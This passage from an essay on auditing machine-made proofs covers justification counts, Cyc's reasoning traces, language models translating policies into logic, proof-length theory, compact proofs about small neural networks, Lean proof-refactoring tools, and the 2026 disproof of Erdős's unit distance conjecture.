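Many conclusions have more than one justification. In *The Justificatory Structure of the NCBO BioPortal Ontologies* (2011), Samantha Bail, Matthew Horridge and colleagues found that most of the biomedical ontologies they examined had conclusions with several justifications. The number can grow exponentially with the number of facts a conclusion needs. If a conclusion needs two facts and each has two independent supports, there are four justifications, because either support for one fact can be combined with either support for the other. With n such facts there are 2ⁿ justifications, or 1,048,576 when n is 20. A person who read one a minute without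 a break would need about two years to read them all.

A better search method can't help here, because the output itself is too long. De Kleer's labels have the same problem. He argued that his system could cope with a thousand assumptions because most combinations of them are contradictory or never come up. But DeCoste and Collins (1991) point out in *CATMS* that combining every set in one label with every set in another can make labels grow exponentially.

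DeCoste and Collins propose stopping the combining partway. If the system treats each of the 20 facts as an assumption, the conclusion's label is a single set of 20 facts, and the two supports for each fact are stored once, with that fact. The system then stores 40 supports instead of a million combinations. Answering a question takes more work, because the system must first determine which of the facts follow from the current premises, but they think the tradeoff is usually worthwhile.

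People can do the same thing when they read. The 20 facts and their 40 supports fit on two pages and contain the same information as the million justifications. For most purposes, an auditor doesn't need the long list anyway. To rely on the conclusion, she needs only one justification whose premises are all true. To remove a false conclusion, she has to break every justification, but in this example she can do that by breaking both supports of any one fact. If each support is a single premise, there are only 20 such pairs. Listing repairs is therefore sometimes far easier than listing justifications, although in some rule bases the opposite is true.

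### Proof libraries and solvers

There are at least three standard answers to what a result in a library like Mathlib depends on, and each omits something an auditor might assume it includes.

A *dependency graph* connects each theorem to the lemmas and definitions that its proof uses. Lean's proof terms refer to all of these by name, so a program can build the graph by following the references. The graph helps find what a change might break. But it describes only one proof, and the theorem may not need everything that proof uses. A different proof of the same theorem could have a very different graph. For example, the short proof about even numbers depends on `Nat.mul_add`, while the version that calls `omega` depends on the lemmas that support that solver. The graph also doesn't separate the definitions in the statement, which belong to the audit surface, from those that appear only in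 the proof.

An *axiom report* exposes a hidden `sorry`, but it leaves out hypotheses. Suppose a theorem about prime numbers takes the Riemann hypothesis as a hypothesis `h`. The report could list only Lean's three standard axioms, because the Riemann hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement and was never declared as an axiom. A reader who looked only at the report would miss it. Like the graph, the report also covers only one proof, so a theorem whose report includes the axiom of choice might have another proof that doesn't use it.

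A *solver core* is the closest of the three to a justification. When a logic solver reports that constraints can't all hold, it can also return a subset that already contradicts itself. The problem of coloring the numbers 1 to 5 has six equations whose numbers must not all get the same color:

```
1 + 1 = 2    1 + 2 = 3    1 + 3 = 4
1 + 4 = 5    2 + 2 = 4    2 + 3 = 5
```

The contradiction doesn't depend on 1 + 2 = 3, so the other five equations form a core. It is also a smallest core, because removing any of the five makes a valid coloring possible. Without 1 + 4 = 5, for example, we could color 1, 4 and 5 red and the others blue. Solvers don't usually guarantee a smallest core, and the one they return may contain constraints that they used but didn't need. Removing constraints one at a time, as with Ana's premises, reduces it to a smallest core. The core shows which five equations conflict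 but not why, so the reader or a certificate has to supply the reason.

### What Cyc promised

Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to give traces for everyday reasoning. Doug Lenat began the project in 1984, and his team spent decades writing down common sense by hand as statements and rules of thumb. Shortly before his death, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus set out what he had learned from it in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). They argue that when a system deduces its answers from explicit knowledge, "the full step-by-step line of reasoning is always available", and people can audit the source of each piece of knowledge. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the answers reach first principles or given facts.

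Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a logic that can express anything we can say in English makes reasoning far too slow, which is why most systems use a simpler one. Ordinary English needs much of that expressive power. For example, "every Swede has a king" means that they all have the same king, but "every Swede has a mother" doesn't mean that they all have the same mother. A sentence about what one government hopes another believes is even harder to express in logic. Lenat and Marcus maintain that Cyc overcomes the tradeoff and reasons in a very expressive logic in real time.

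Cyc can plausibly store its reasoning steps, since MYCIN did so with far fewer resources. It is less clear whether those steps make a useful audit trail. Lenat and Marcus write that almost everything such a system knows is true only by default, so an answer may depend on weighing arguments for and against it. A complete trace would then have to include the losing arguments as well as the winning one. Lenat and Marcus also want explanations to be concise and fitted to what the user already knows. That is sensible for a conversation, but it means a person or program decides what to leave out, so an auditor would want the unfiltered version too.

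There is little independent evidence either way. In 2003, the pilot of Project Halo tested three teams' systems on chemistry exam questions. Graders marked the explanations as well as the answers, and the system from Lenat's company, Cycorp, got the lowest marks for explanation. The test is old and covers one subject, so it is weak evidence about Cyc in 2023, but it suggests that a complete derivation can make a poor explanation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that one reason may be that the system is closed. Cyc's selling point is that people can inspect its reasoning, and a customer may be able to audit a particular answer, but outside researchers can't sample a thousand answers and count how often the traces are sound.

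### When a language model writes the premises

Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models, and researchers have since built many smaller systems along those lines. Typically, a language model translates a text and a question into logic, a solver or rule engine derives the answer, and the user gets the answer with its trace. The model may then translate the trace back into English. The 2025 paper on the "16+2 desiderata" proposes doing the reasoning with s(CASP), a logic-programming system. s(CASP) works backward from the question, much as MYCIN did, but uses a few general mechanisms where Cyc has many specialized ones. Its applications include a chatbot.

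This is a real improvement over asking the model to explain itself. The solver computes the answer from the premises in the trace, whereas a model's own explanation may have little to do with how it got its answer. But the trace ends at the formal premises, and the model wrote those. Take this sentence from a hospital's policy: "Patients over 65 or with kidney disease who take this drug need a blood test." A model could translate it in two ways:

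```
(over65 ∨ kidneyDisease) ∧ takesDrug → needsTest
over65 ∨ (kidneyDisease ∧ takesDrug) → needsTest
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". Only the lower version requires a test for a 70-year-old patient who doesn't take the drug. The solver would produce a flawless trace from either version. If the model's formula has a syntax error, the solver's error message helps the model fix it, but the solver gives no error message when the model chooses the wrong reading.

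One defence against mistranslation is to translate a statement several times and test whether the translations are logically equivalent. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon do this in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) to check statements against a company's policies, which language models first turn into logic with optional help from people. They report soundness above 99 percent on their benchmarks, meaning the system almost never approved a statement it shouldn't have. A system can achieve this partly by declining to approve statements when the translations disagree, so the figure doesn't measure how many correct statements it confirms. Repeated translation of the statement also doesn't protect against errors in the translation of the policy itself, which the people who helped may have missed too.

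Disagreement between translations is useful because a solver can look for a case where they give different answers. For the blood test, it would find a case such as a 70-year-old who doesn't take the drug. A nurse who can't read the formulas can say at once whether that patient needs a test.

Even the newest models mistranslate some mathematics into Lean, and mathematics is usually less ambiguous than a hospital's policies, so auditors should expect errors in translated policies too. A trace can show the auditor which translations to check. If the system stores each formal premise with the sentence it came from, a justification with three premises leaves only three pairs to compare, even if the policy runs to hundreds of pages. Comparing the pairs can reveal a bad translation, but not a sentence that the model skipped. Suppose the policy adds, two pages later, that nobody needs a blood test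 within three months of the last one, and the model leaves this out. Every premise in the trace is then a faithful translation and every step follows, but the patient still gets a test she doesn't need. Somebody has to read the policy itself to find the mistake.

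## How far a proof can be shortened

Lemmas shorten proofs in the same way that intermediate facts reduce a million justifications to two pages. Suppose a ladder obeys two rules: rung 0 is reachable, and if any rung is reachable, so is the next one up. To prove that rung 2³⁰ is reachable, we can use 30 short lemmas:

```
Lemma 1:   if rung x is reachable, so is x + 2     (use the rule twice)
Lemma 2:   if rung x is reachable, so is x + 4     (use Lemma 1 twice)
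Lemma 3:   if rung x is reachable, so is x + 8     (use Lemma 2 twice)
...
Lemma 30:  if rung x is reachable, so is x + 2³⁰   (use Lemma 29 twice)
```

A proof with 30 lemmas, each using the previous one twice, can fit on a page. Replacing each use of a lemma with its proof doubles the number of steps at each level, so n lemmas become about 2ⁿ steps, and 30 become about 1.07 billion.

A proof that only climbs rung by rung needs all 2³⁰ steps. Suppose it left out the step from rung 17 to rung 18. On a ladder where only rungs 0 to 17 are reachable, every remaining step would still be correct, since a step means only that if its lower rung is reachable, the next one is too. But the conclusion would be false, so the proof would be invalid. This argument comes from *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998), a survey of what logicians know about proof length.

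### Proofs without lemmas

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. We prove A, then prove the conclusion from A, and the conclusion need not mention A. In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that any statement provable in pure logic with cuts can also be proved without them. A cut-free proof is easier to audit in one way, because every formula in it is a piece of the final statement, with particular terms filled in, so the reader never meets a new idea. But removing the cuts can make a proof far more than twice as long.

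To see why, we call a number x *strong* if rung y + 2ˣ is reachable whenever rung y is. The number 0 is strong, because 2⁰ is 1 and the next rung is always reachable. If x is strong then so is x + 1, because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. Strong numbers therefore satisfy the same two rules as reachable rungs, so we can repeat the construction. We call x *very strong* if y + 2ˣ is strong whenever y is. If x is very strong, then 2ˣ is strong, so rung 2 to the power 2ˣ is reachable.

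Each further level adds only a little to the proof, but its rung is 2 raised to the power of the previous rung. Starting from 0, the levels reach rungs 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A cut-free proof for the sixth level needs at least that many lines. Pudlak also gives an upper limit on how much longer a proof becomes when its cuts are removed. This limit depends mainly on how complicated the formulas in the original proof are. A long list of simple lemmas grows much less when expanded than a few layers of concepts built on concepts.

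Suppose we add a rule that a certain rung is *not* reachable, where the rung's number is a tower of 2¹⁰⁰ twos, each the exponent of the one below. The rules then contradict each other, but any derivation of the contradiction, even with lemmas, is too long for anyone to write down. So if a program finds no contradiction among a theorem's hypotheses, they may still be impossible to satisfy together, though an example that satisfies them all would prove that they can hold. Rohit Parikh studied systems like this in 1971.

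### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs, and by more than any computable factor. Kurt Gödel announced this in 1936 for a series of systems in which the first deals with numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of k steps in one system but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in the system before it.

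Gödel never published a proof. In 1952 and 1971, other logicians proved the version that counts symbols, according to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021). Gödel counted steps, and the first publicly known proof of that version appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994).

For example, let T be a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

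1. Suppose G did have such a proof. Then T proves G. But T can also check that proof symbol by symbol, and so prove that G has a short proof, which contradicts G. Since T is consistent, this can't happen, and G is true.
2. T can still prove G, by going through every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. That proof is finite, but by step 1 it has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.
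3. Now add the axiom "T is consistent". The stronger system can simply formalize step 1. The length of that proof depends on how many digits it takes to write the limit, and hardly at all on the size of the limit.

If we replace 10¹⁰⁰ with the output of a short program for some very fast-growing function, the gap becomes as large as we like.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that any axiom A that T can't already prove gives the speed-up, not just an unusual one like G. Suppose the saving from A had a computable limit, and take any sentence B. The sentence "A or B" follows from A in a line or two, so if T can prove "A or B" without the axiom, it must have a proof below some length that we can calculate. A program could then check whether T proves "A or B" by searching all proofs up to that length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with "not A".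 The program would therefore decide what follows from that system, and no program can do this for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic.

An auditor who accepts a shorter proof of this kind also accepts the extra axiom, which at least appears in the axiom report. Sometimes extra vocabulary is enough to shorten a proof. The set theory ZFC and a variant called GB prove exactly the same statements about sets, but GB also has terms for classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. Pudlak showed that some statements have GB proofs that are shorter than their ZFC proofs by a tower of exponents.

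### Pigeons and definitions

The pigeonhole principle shows the value of vocabulary in a much simpler logic. If n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two of them share a hole. We can encode this for a logic solver using one true-or-false variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. We then require that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one, and ask the solver to derive a contradiction.

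Resolution, the method behind most such solvers, has one rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". *The intractability of resolution* (Haken, 1985) shows that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, so no polynomial in the size of the problem bounds their length.

Stephen Cook found short proofs by allowing new definitions. His idea was to remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was sitting in that hole, it moves to the place the removed pigeon has left:

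```
new(i, j)  =  old(i, j)  or  (old(i, last hole) and old(last pigeon, j))
```

Here `old(i, j)` means that pigeon i was in hole j before the move, and `new(i, j)` means that it is there afterward. A few resolution steps for each pair of pigeons and each hole show that every remaining pigeon still has a hole and that no two share one. After enough rounds, only two pigeons and one hole remain, so both pigeons must be in that hole, which contradicts the rule that no two share. The proof's length grows only like n⁴, and people have since found proofs that grow like n³.

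The standard certificate format for solvers permits such definitions, but most solvers don't find the right one. The two-petabyte certificate from the previous decade may be long because the solver missed a good definition, or because none exists.

*Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short proofs of the principle in ordinary textbook logic, without new definitions. In that logic a line can be any formula, so it can express how many pigeons there are, while a line in resolution is only a list of alternatives. The length of the proof depends on whether it can express the useful concept, with or without new definitions. When Pudlak wrote, it was an open problem whether definitions ever shorten proofs exponentially in textbook logic, though he conjectured that they do.

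Concepts like Cook's appear only in the proof, so they don't enlarge the audit surface. A person who wants to know why the result holds has to learn them, but that is much easier than reading an exponentially long proof.

### Looking for the shortest proof

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every possible text takes time exponential in n. Gödel thought it entirely possible that the time needed grows only like n or n². In that case, he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

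Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for an enormous class of other search problems. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but they haven't proved it. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves only that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, as Gödel had claimed. Buss also argues informally against a fast method, because it would make mathematical discovery easy, and discovery is hard for people and machines, even when they work together. The recent successes of AI models don't refute this argument, because a system can find many proofs without being able to tell reliably when no short one exists.

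In practice, the kernel can immediately check a shorter proof if somebody offers one, but an auditor with a long proof usually can't establish that no shorter one exists.

### Are long machine proofs just untidy?

Some short statements have only very long proofs. If the length of a provable statement put a computable limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit, but no program can decide this for every statement. Nobody knows whether the short statements with only very long proofs include many that people care about.

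The theorems don't help much in determining how far the proof of a real theorem can be shortened. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that the ideal result would be a proof that some real theorem, such as the four-color theorem, has no short proof in a reasonable system, and that this was "a very distant goal". Logicians had lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements like G, or for natural ones in very weak systems like resolution. He also pointed out that even the ideal result might settle little, because a theorem with no feasible proof from the standard axioms of set theory might have one if we added the plausible axiom that those axioms are consistent.

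Most long machine proofs may be long only because they are untidy, as first proofs often are. Paolo Ruffini's argument that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree took 500 pages and had a gap. Niels Abel later proved the result in nine pages. Training that rewards a model when Lean accepts its proof also does nothing to discourage it from proving the same lemma repeatedly.

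The other expectation is that some of these theorems have only long proofs. The famous examples of shortening are a biased sample, because we hear about a short proof only if somebody found it. Nobody has yet found a short proof of the four-color theorem. A statement about a finite coloring might be true only because each of a vast number of cases happens to fail, with no common reason.

Language models' proofs about general mathematical structures are probably long in large part because they are untidy, since they already contain lemmas and definitions that someone can reorganize. Untidiness is a less convincing explanation for the length of solver certificates. Even after a great deal of tidying, a proof may still be too long for a person to read, since one with 17 million lines would still have 17,000 after shrinking by a factor of a thousand.

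### Compact proofs about neural networks

Researchers have measured how understanding affects proof length in one unusual setting, proofs about small neural networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 tiny transformers, each trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof establishes a network's minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. It combines a general theorem, that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, with a record of that calculation for one network. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

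Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. They pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. This knowledge allows much shorter proofs:

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its parts, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
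| Also use the explanation of how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanations are only approximately right, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever they leave out. Suppose two parts of the network both depend on the same input number. A short proof takes the worst number for each part separately, even though the input can't be both numbers at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by using the fact that one of the parts hardly varies in certain respects. Without this, the guarantee in the last row would be 34.9 percent for a proof of about the same length.

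Unexplained structure in the network was the main obstacle to a shorter proof. The table of numbers that determines attention is very close to one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But the network builds this table by multiplying several others. When the proof approximated each of those separately to save work, it had to allow for all the small errors lining up in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, some true statements about neural networks have only long proofs, even though nobody designed those statements to be hard to prove.

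Later work supports the link between explanation and proof length. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on an earlier published explanation of such networks never guaranteed accuracy above 0 percent. A more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and checking took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For many of the networks where the proof failed, Wu and colleagues examined the network's internals and found that the explanation was wrong. They caution that a failed proof alone is weak evidence against an explanation, since a true explanation can still lead to a wasteful proof.

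These networks are very small, and people had to devise the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features across several layers. In small language models that write children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type, but its errors are too large for it to guarantee anything about a whole model.

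Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask the more limited question of how far a readable stand-in for part of a language model can differ from the original when someone rewords the input. They obtained certified limits on this difference for GPT-2, a 2019 model, and lowered the limit for one stand-in by about 90 percent by training it to be easier to verify. But the mismatch grows in later layers, and the verifiers can't yet handle even this model as a whole.

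## Rewriting a machine-made proof for human readers

People usually understand a long proof by learning its main lemmas and how they fit together, and they leave the rest to a computer or a specialist. Rearranging a proof may therefore make it readable even if nobody can shorten it. Models seldom write proofs that can be read this way. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Lean solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal solution.

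Getting from a checked proof to one that people can learn from takes about six steps:

1. Remove whatever the proof doesn't use. Lean can flag tactics that change nothing, and the dependency graph shows which lemmas never feed into the theorem.
2. Find the main lemmas and name them. A good candidate has a short statement, a long proof and several uses.
3. Replace local notions with standard ones, and find out which parts are already in the literature. A reader who recognizes a lemma as a known theorem can skip its proof. This step also gives credit where it is due. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used existing ideas without proper citation, which experts discovered by going through a paper of nearly 250 pages.
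4. Arrange the argument in levels of detail.
5. Write the exposition. It should explain the main idea, why the obvious approach fails, and where the proof uses each hypothesis.
6. Ask somebody to reconstruct the key steps from the exposition, without Lean or a language model. If they get stuck, the exposition probably lacks something.

The first four steps can take place inside Lean, where the kernel rejects any rewrite that no longer proves the theorem, but the last two steps have no such check.

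### Levels of detail

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that authors number the steps of a proof and put the proof of each step one level below it. For example, a 1987 competition problem asks for the value of 3x²y² when x and y are integers with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. In Lamport's style, a solution might look like this:

```
1. y² ≤ 517
     1.1  y²(3x² + 1) = 30x² + 517       (rearrange the equation)
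     1.2  30x² + 517 ≤ 517(3x² + 1)      (because 30 ≤ 3 · 517)
     1.3  y² ≤ 517                       (combine, divide by 3x² + 1)
2. y is between −22 and 22               (because 23² = 529)
3. 3x²y² = 588                           (try all 45 values of y)
```

Someone who already believes line 1 can skip the three lines below it. But the layout alone may not improve understanding much, since the experiment on structured proofs described earlier had mixed results.

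Large Lean projects usually use a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical prose that links each definition and lemma to its Lean counterpart and includes a graph of which results use which. According to *LeanArchitect* (2026), the term comes from Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint. People usually write the blueprint first, as a plan for the Lean proof. For a machine-made proof, somebody has to write it from the finished code.

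A blueprint can misrepresent what Lean has checked. Its graph shows a result in green once the authors mark the Lean proof as complete, but that result may link to a weaker statement or to one that assumes something unproved. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) uses scripts to search for names and comments that indicate such substitutes. The scripts can't recognize a weak statement that nobody has labeled, so a mathematician still has to compare the prose with the Lean code.

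Blueprints also go out of date as the code changes. A checklist in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) covers Lean theorems missing from the blueprint, blueprint entries with no Lean counterpart, and dependency arrows that no longer match what the proofs use. *LeanArchitect* describes a tool that reduces this problem by extracting the blueprint's data from the Lean files.

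### Tools that shorten and restructure proofs

Three recent systems automate parts of the first three steps. Gu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model (seven billion parameters) to shorten Lean proofs. In each round of one training method, the model wrote four new versions of each of about 145,000 proofs. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the model trained on the shortest valid version if it was at least 20 percent shorter than the original. To shorten a new proof, a program first deletes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes 64 candidates in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more. The shortest valid candidate from each round becomes the starting point for the next. One proof went from 1,097 tokens (the paper's unit of length) to 76.

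*Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing language model without further training. The model is given advice from 9,237 rewriting strategies distilled from over 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs. For each proof, the system retrieves strategies that seem to fit, plans a series of changes, makes them one at a time, and sends Lean's error messages back to the model so it can fix the errors.

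Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, aim for better structure instead of fewer lines. Their system works in four phases:

1. Extract fragments of the proof and turn each into a separate theorem.
2. Group similar fragments and design general lemmas that cover them.
3. Prove the new lemmas.
4. Rewrite the original proof so that it uses them.

An AI judge scored the results on five qualities, including structure and readability, and deducted points for unused lemmas and lemmas that only wrap another lemma. The baseline in the table is a general coding agent with instructions for restructuring Lean proofs.

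| System | Test proofs | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer | 194 from miniF2F (competition problems) | 88% shorter |
| | 75 from PutnamBench (university competition) | 57% shorter |
| | 4 from the 2025 Olympiad | 49% shorter |
| Lean Refactor | The same 194 | 88% shorter |
| | The same 75 | 70% shorter |
| | 66 from the 2025 Putnam competition | 79% shorter |
| | Samples from four research projects | 20–34% shorter |
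| Proof-Refactor | 96 from PutnamBench | 6.5% fewer words; readability 4.18 (baseline 3.67) |
| | 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition | 4.5% fewer words; readability 4.26 (baseline 3.99) |

The largest reductions were in proofs that models had written for competition problems. People wrote the proofs in the research projects, and those had less to remove. The miniF2F proofs were also short, averaging 334 tokens, and Gu and colleagues found longer proofs harder to shorten. We can't tell from these results how much a proof with millions of lines would shrink.

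The readability scores also call for caution. When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they and the AI judge preferred the same version in 75 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The reviewers used the same scoring guide as the judge, so this agreement doesn't show whether anyone understood the restructured proofs better.

### Why shorter isn't always easier

A proof can become shorter because a powerful tactic now performs steps that used to be written out. Lu and colleagues found that a proof's length poorly predicts how long Lean takes to compile it. When they chose strategies for shortness alone, the miniF2F proofs took about twice as long to compile on average, mainly because a few became far slower. Lean still had to do the work in those proofs, but a reader could no longer see it.

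But hidden work isn't always bad for the reader. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, took Lean proofs from published AI papers and cleaned them up by hand. Many steps were irrelevant because the models hadn't made full use of the tactics they called. Even after trimming, she could choose among different proofs of the same statement, some much easier to follow than others. She recommends a style she describes as "hard to write but easy to read", in which proofs have few steps and each step calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope.

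Her solution to the 1987 problem is an example. It shows that y² is at most 517, concludes that y lies between −22 and 22, and has the computer check each case. Readers don't need to see all 45 cases, because they know what the computer is checking and why the list is complete. A single call to a general search tactic might be shorter, but the reader would learn only that the search succeeded.

Whether a computation counts as one clear step depends on the reader. The call to `omega` in the even-number theorem is clear to someone who knows that the claim is linear arithmetic, but not to a student learning about even numbers for the first time.

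Macbeth rarely saw AI-generated proofs in this style, and she suggests the style may be scarce in the training data. Some of the tactics are new, and people seldom write such proofs. One tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself with the result of its calculation, so its name doesn't appear in finished proofs. Her talk was in April 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Comparing two versions of a proof

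After a rewrite, an auditor can use a program to check that the statement hasn't changed and that the new proof uses no extra axioms. It is harder to tell whether the new proof uses the same argument as the old one. Lean doesn't help, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests 19 ways to measure the difference between two proofs, using five proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Three are versions of Euclid's proof, which multiplies the primes in any finite list and adds 1 to get a number with a prime factor not on the list. Christian Goldbach's proof uses a sequence of numbers that share no prime factors, and Hillel Furstenberg's uses topology. Intuitively, the rewritten versions of Euclid's proof should be closest to the original, then Goldbach's, then Furstenberg's.

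Comparing the raw text of the proofs couldn't distinguish a rewrite from a new argument. Comparing their dependencies worked much better. This method lists everything each proof uses, directly or indirectly, and calculates the share the two have in common. If two proofs each use ten lemmas and have eight in common, they use 12 different lemmas between them, so the overlap is 8/12, or 2/3, and the distance is 1/3. Dependency measures also did best in a second test, with 19 Lean proofs of three theorems.

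Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs use very different vocabulary, but given any list of primes, they produce the same prime that the list lacks. For the list 2, 3, 5, that prime is 2 · 3 · 5 + 1 = 31. Two proofs can therefore be similar in one respect and very different in another, and Nikolaou recommends reporting several measures together.

The tests are small, and the "correct" order came from Nikolaou's own intuition, so ratings from other mathematicians would be a useful next step. Tidying a proof also poses a practical problem, because a proof that cites a library theorem can look very different from one that proves the theorem on the spot, even though replacing such a passage with a citation is often what a reader needs.

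### Expositions written by a language model

A language model can also write the exposition. *AIProver* (2026) argues that translating Lean into prose is easier than the reverse, because the Lean text states every hypothesis and names each fact it uses. Most errors are therefore omissions or inaccurate paraphrases, which a judge can catch by comparing the two texts. The method in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) explains each step of a Lean proof and then summarizes the explanations, following the proof's structure. This method could supply the levels of detail at the same time.

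This is convincing for a page of Lean. But an exposition of a very long proof has to leave out almost everything, so a judge can't count every omission as an error, even though the missing part may be the hard one. Good writing doesn't show that an exposition is reliable either. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that bad mathematicians used to be bad writers too, but that AI has made writing quality an unreliable signal. Someone who read only OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper couldn't see the mismatches between it and its Lean code.

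Several tests can expose an exposition that doesn't match:

- Link each claim to a named Lean lemma and compare them one pair at a time. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that works in the opposite direction, splitting a written proof in Euclidean geometry into segments and formalizing it to follow them.
- Give the exposition, without the Lean file, to a person or another model, and have them state its lemmas in Lean. Then try to prove that each new statement is equivalent to the original. A pair that resists proof deserves a closer look.
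- If the exposition calls a hypothesis essential, remove the hypothesis and run the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the exposition is wrong.
- Give the model a different proof of the same theorem. An exposition of Furstenberg's proof should hardly resemble one of Euclid's. If the two come out alike, the model is probably describing a proof it remembers.

The last step of the procedure, reconstruction, tests whether the exposition teaches anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers and his group at Cambridge have an idea that could make this measurable: define a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints from which experts could rebuild it. An expert can always replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so they suggest the measure 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to rebuild the proof. An exposition that reduces a difficult proof to a few short hints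 has probably found its main ideas. Gowers presents this as an informal notion, and it would be hard to calculate.

Researchers can also reconstruct some proofs numerically. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) took other researchers' difficult proof about heat flow in disordered quantum systems and carried out its central construction on a computer for chains of up to 32 particles. At the smallest couplings they tried, the construction succeeded six to seven orders of magnitude more often than the proof guarantees. This can't establish the theorem for chains of every length, but it gives physicists evidence for the mechanism in terms they already understand. Scardicchio and Sondhi expect such "human friendly" checks to matter more as AI-generated proofs become common.

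### The unit distance counterexample

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős. Suppose we place n points in the plane and count the pairs that are exactly 1 apart. Erdős found arrangements, based on a square grid, in which the count grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the count stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. The model found arrangements in which the count exceeds n¹⁺ᵋ for some fixed ε > 0.

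*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a paper with a digested proof, came out alongside the announcement. It lists nine authors, although Kallel and El Louadi credit it to five mathematicians. Its argument is built around two lemmas.

The first lemma is geometric. It shows that a regular grid in a space with many complex dimensions produces many unit distances in the plane if it contains many special points, whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Cutting out a bounded piece of the grid and keeping only one coordinate of each point gives a set of points in the plane. Whenever two points in the piece differ by a special point, their images in the plane are exactly 1 apart.

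The second lemma uses grids that come from number fields (number systems that extend the fractions) to show that there are enough special points. Known theorems then provide suitable number fields of higher and higher dimension.

The model's proof was correct but more complicated. It used many prime numbers and had to balance how many it used against how sparse the grid became. After reading it, Will Sawin realized that a single prime was enough if he used high powers of the factors it splits into. The authors also traced the main ideas to earlier papers, some of which the model's paper did not properly cite.

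This rewrite had several advantages. The nine started from a version of the model's text that people had already improved using OpenAI's Codex, and one of the nine, Arul Shankar, found it "quite well written up". They also had more than a day. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access, and that Daniel Litt spent a weekend on variants after checking the proof. Above all, the argument was short. Victor Wang writes that a complete proof of a few pages made verification fairly smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

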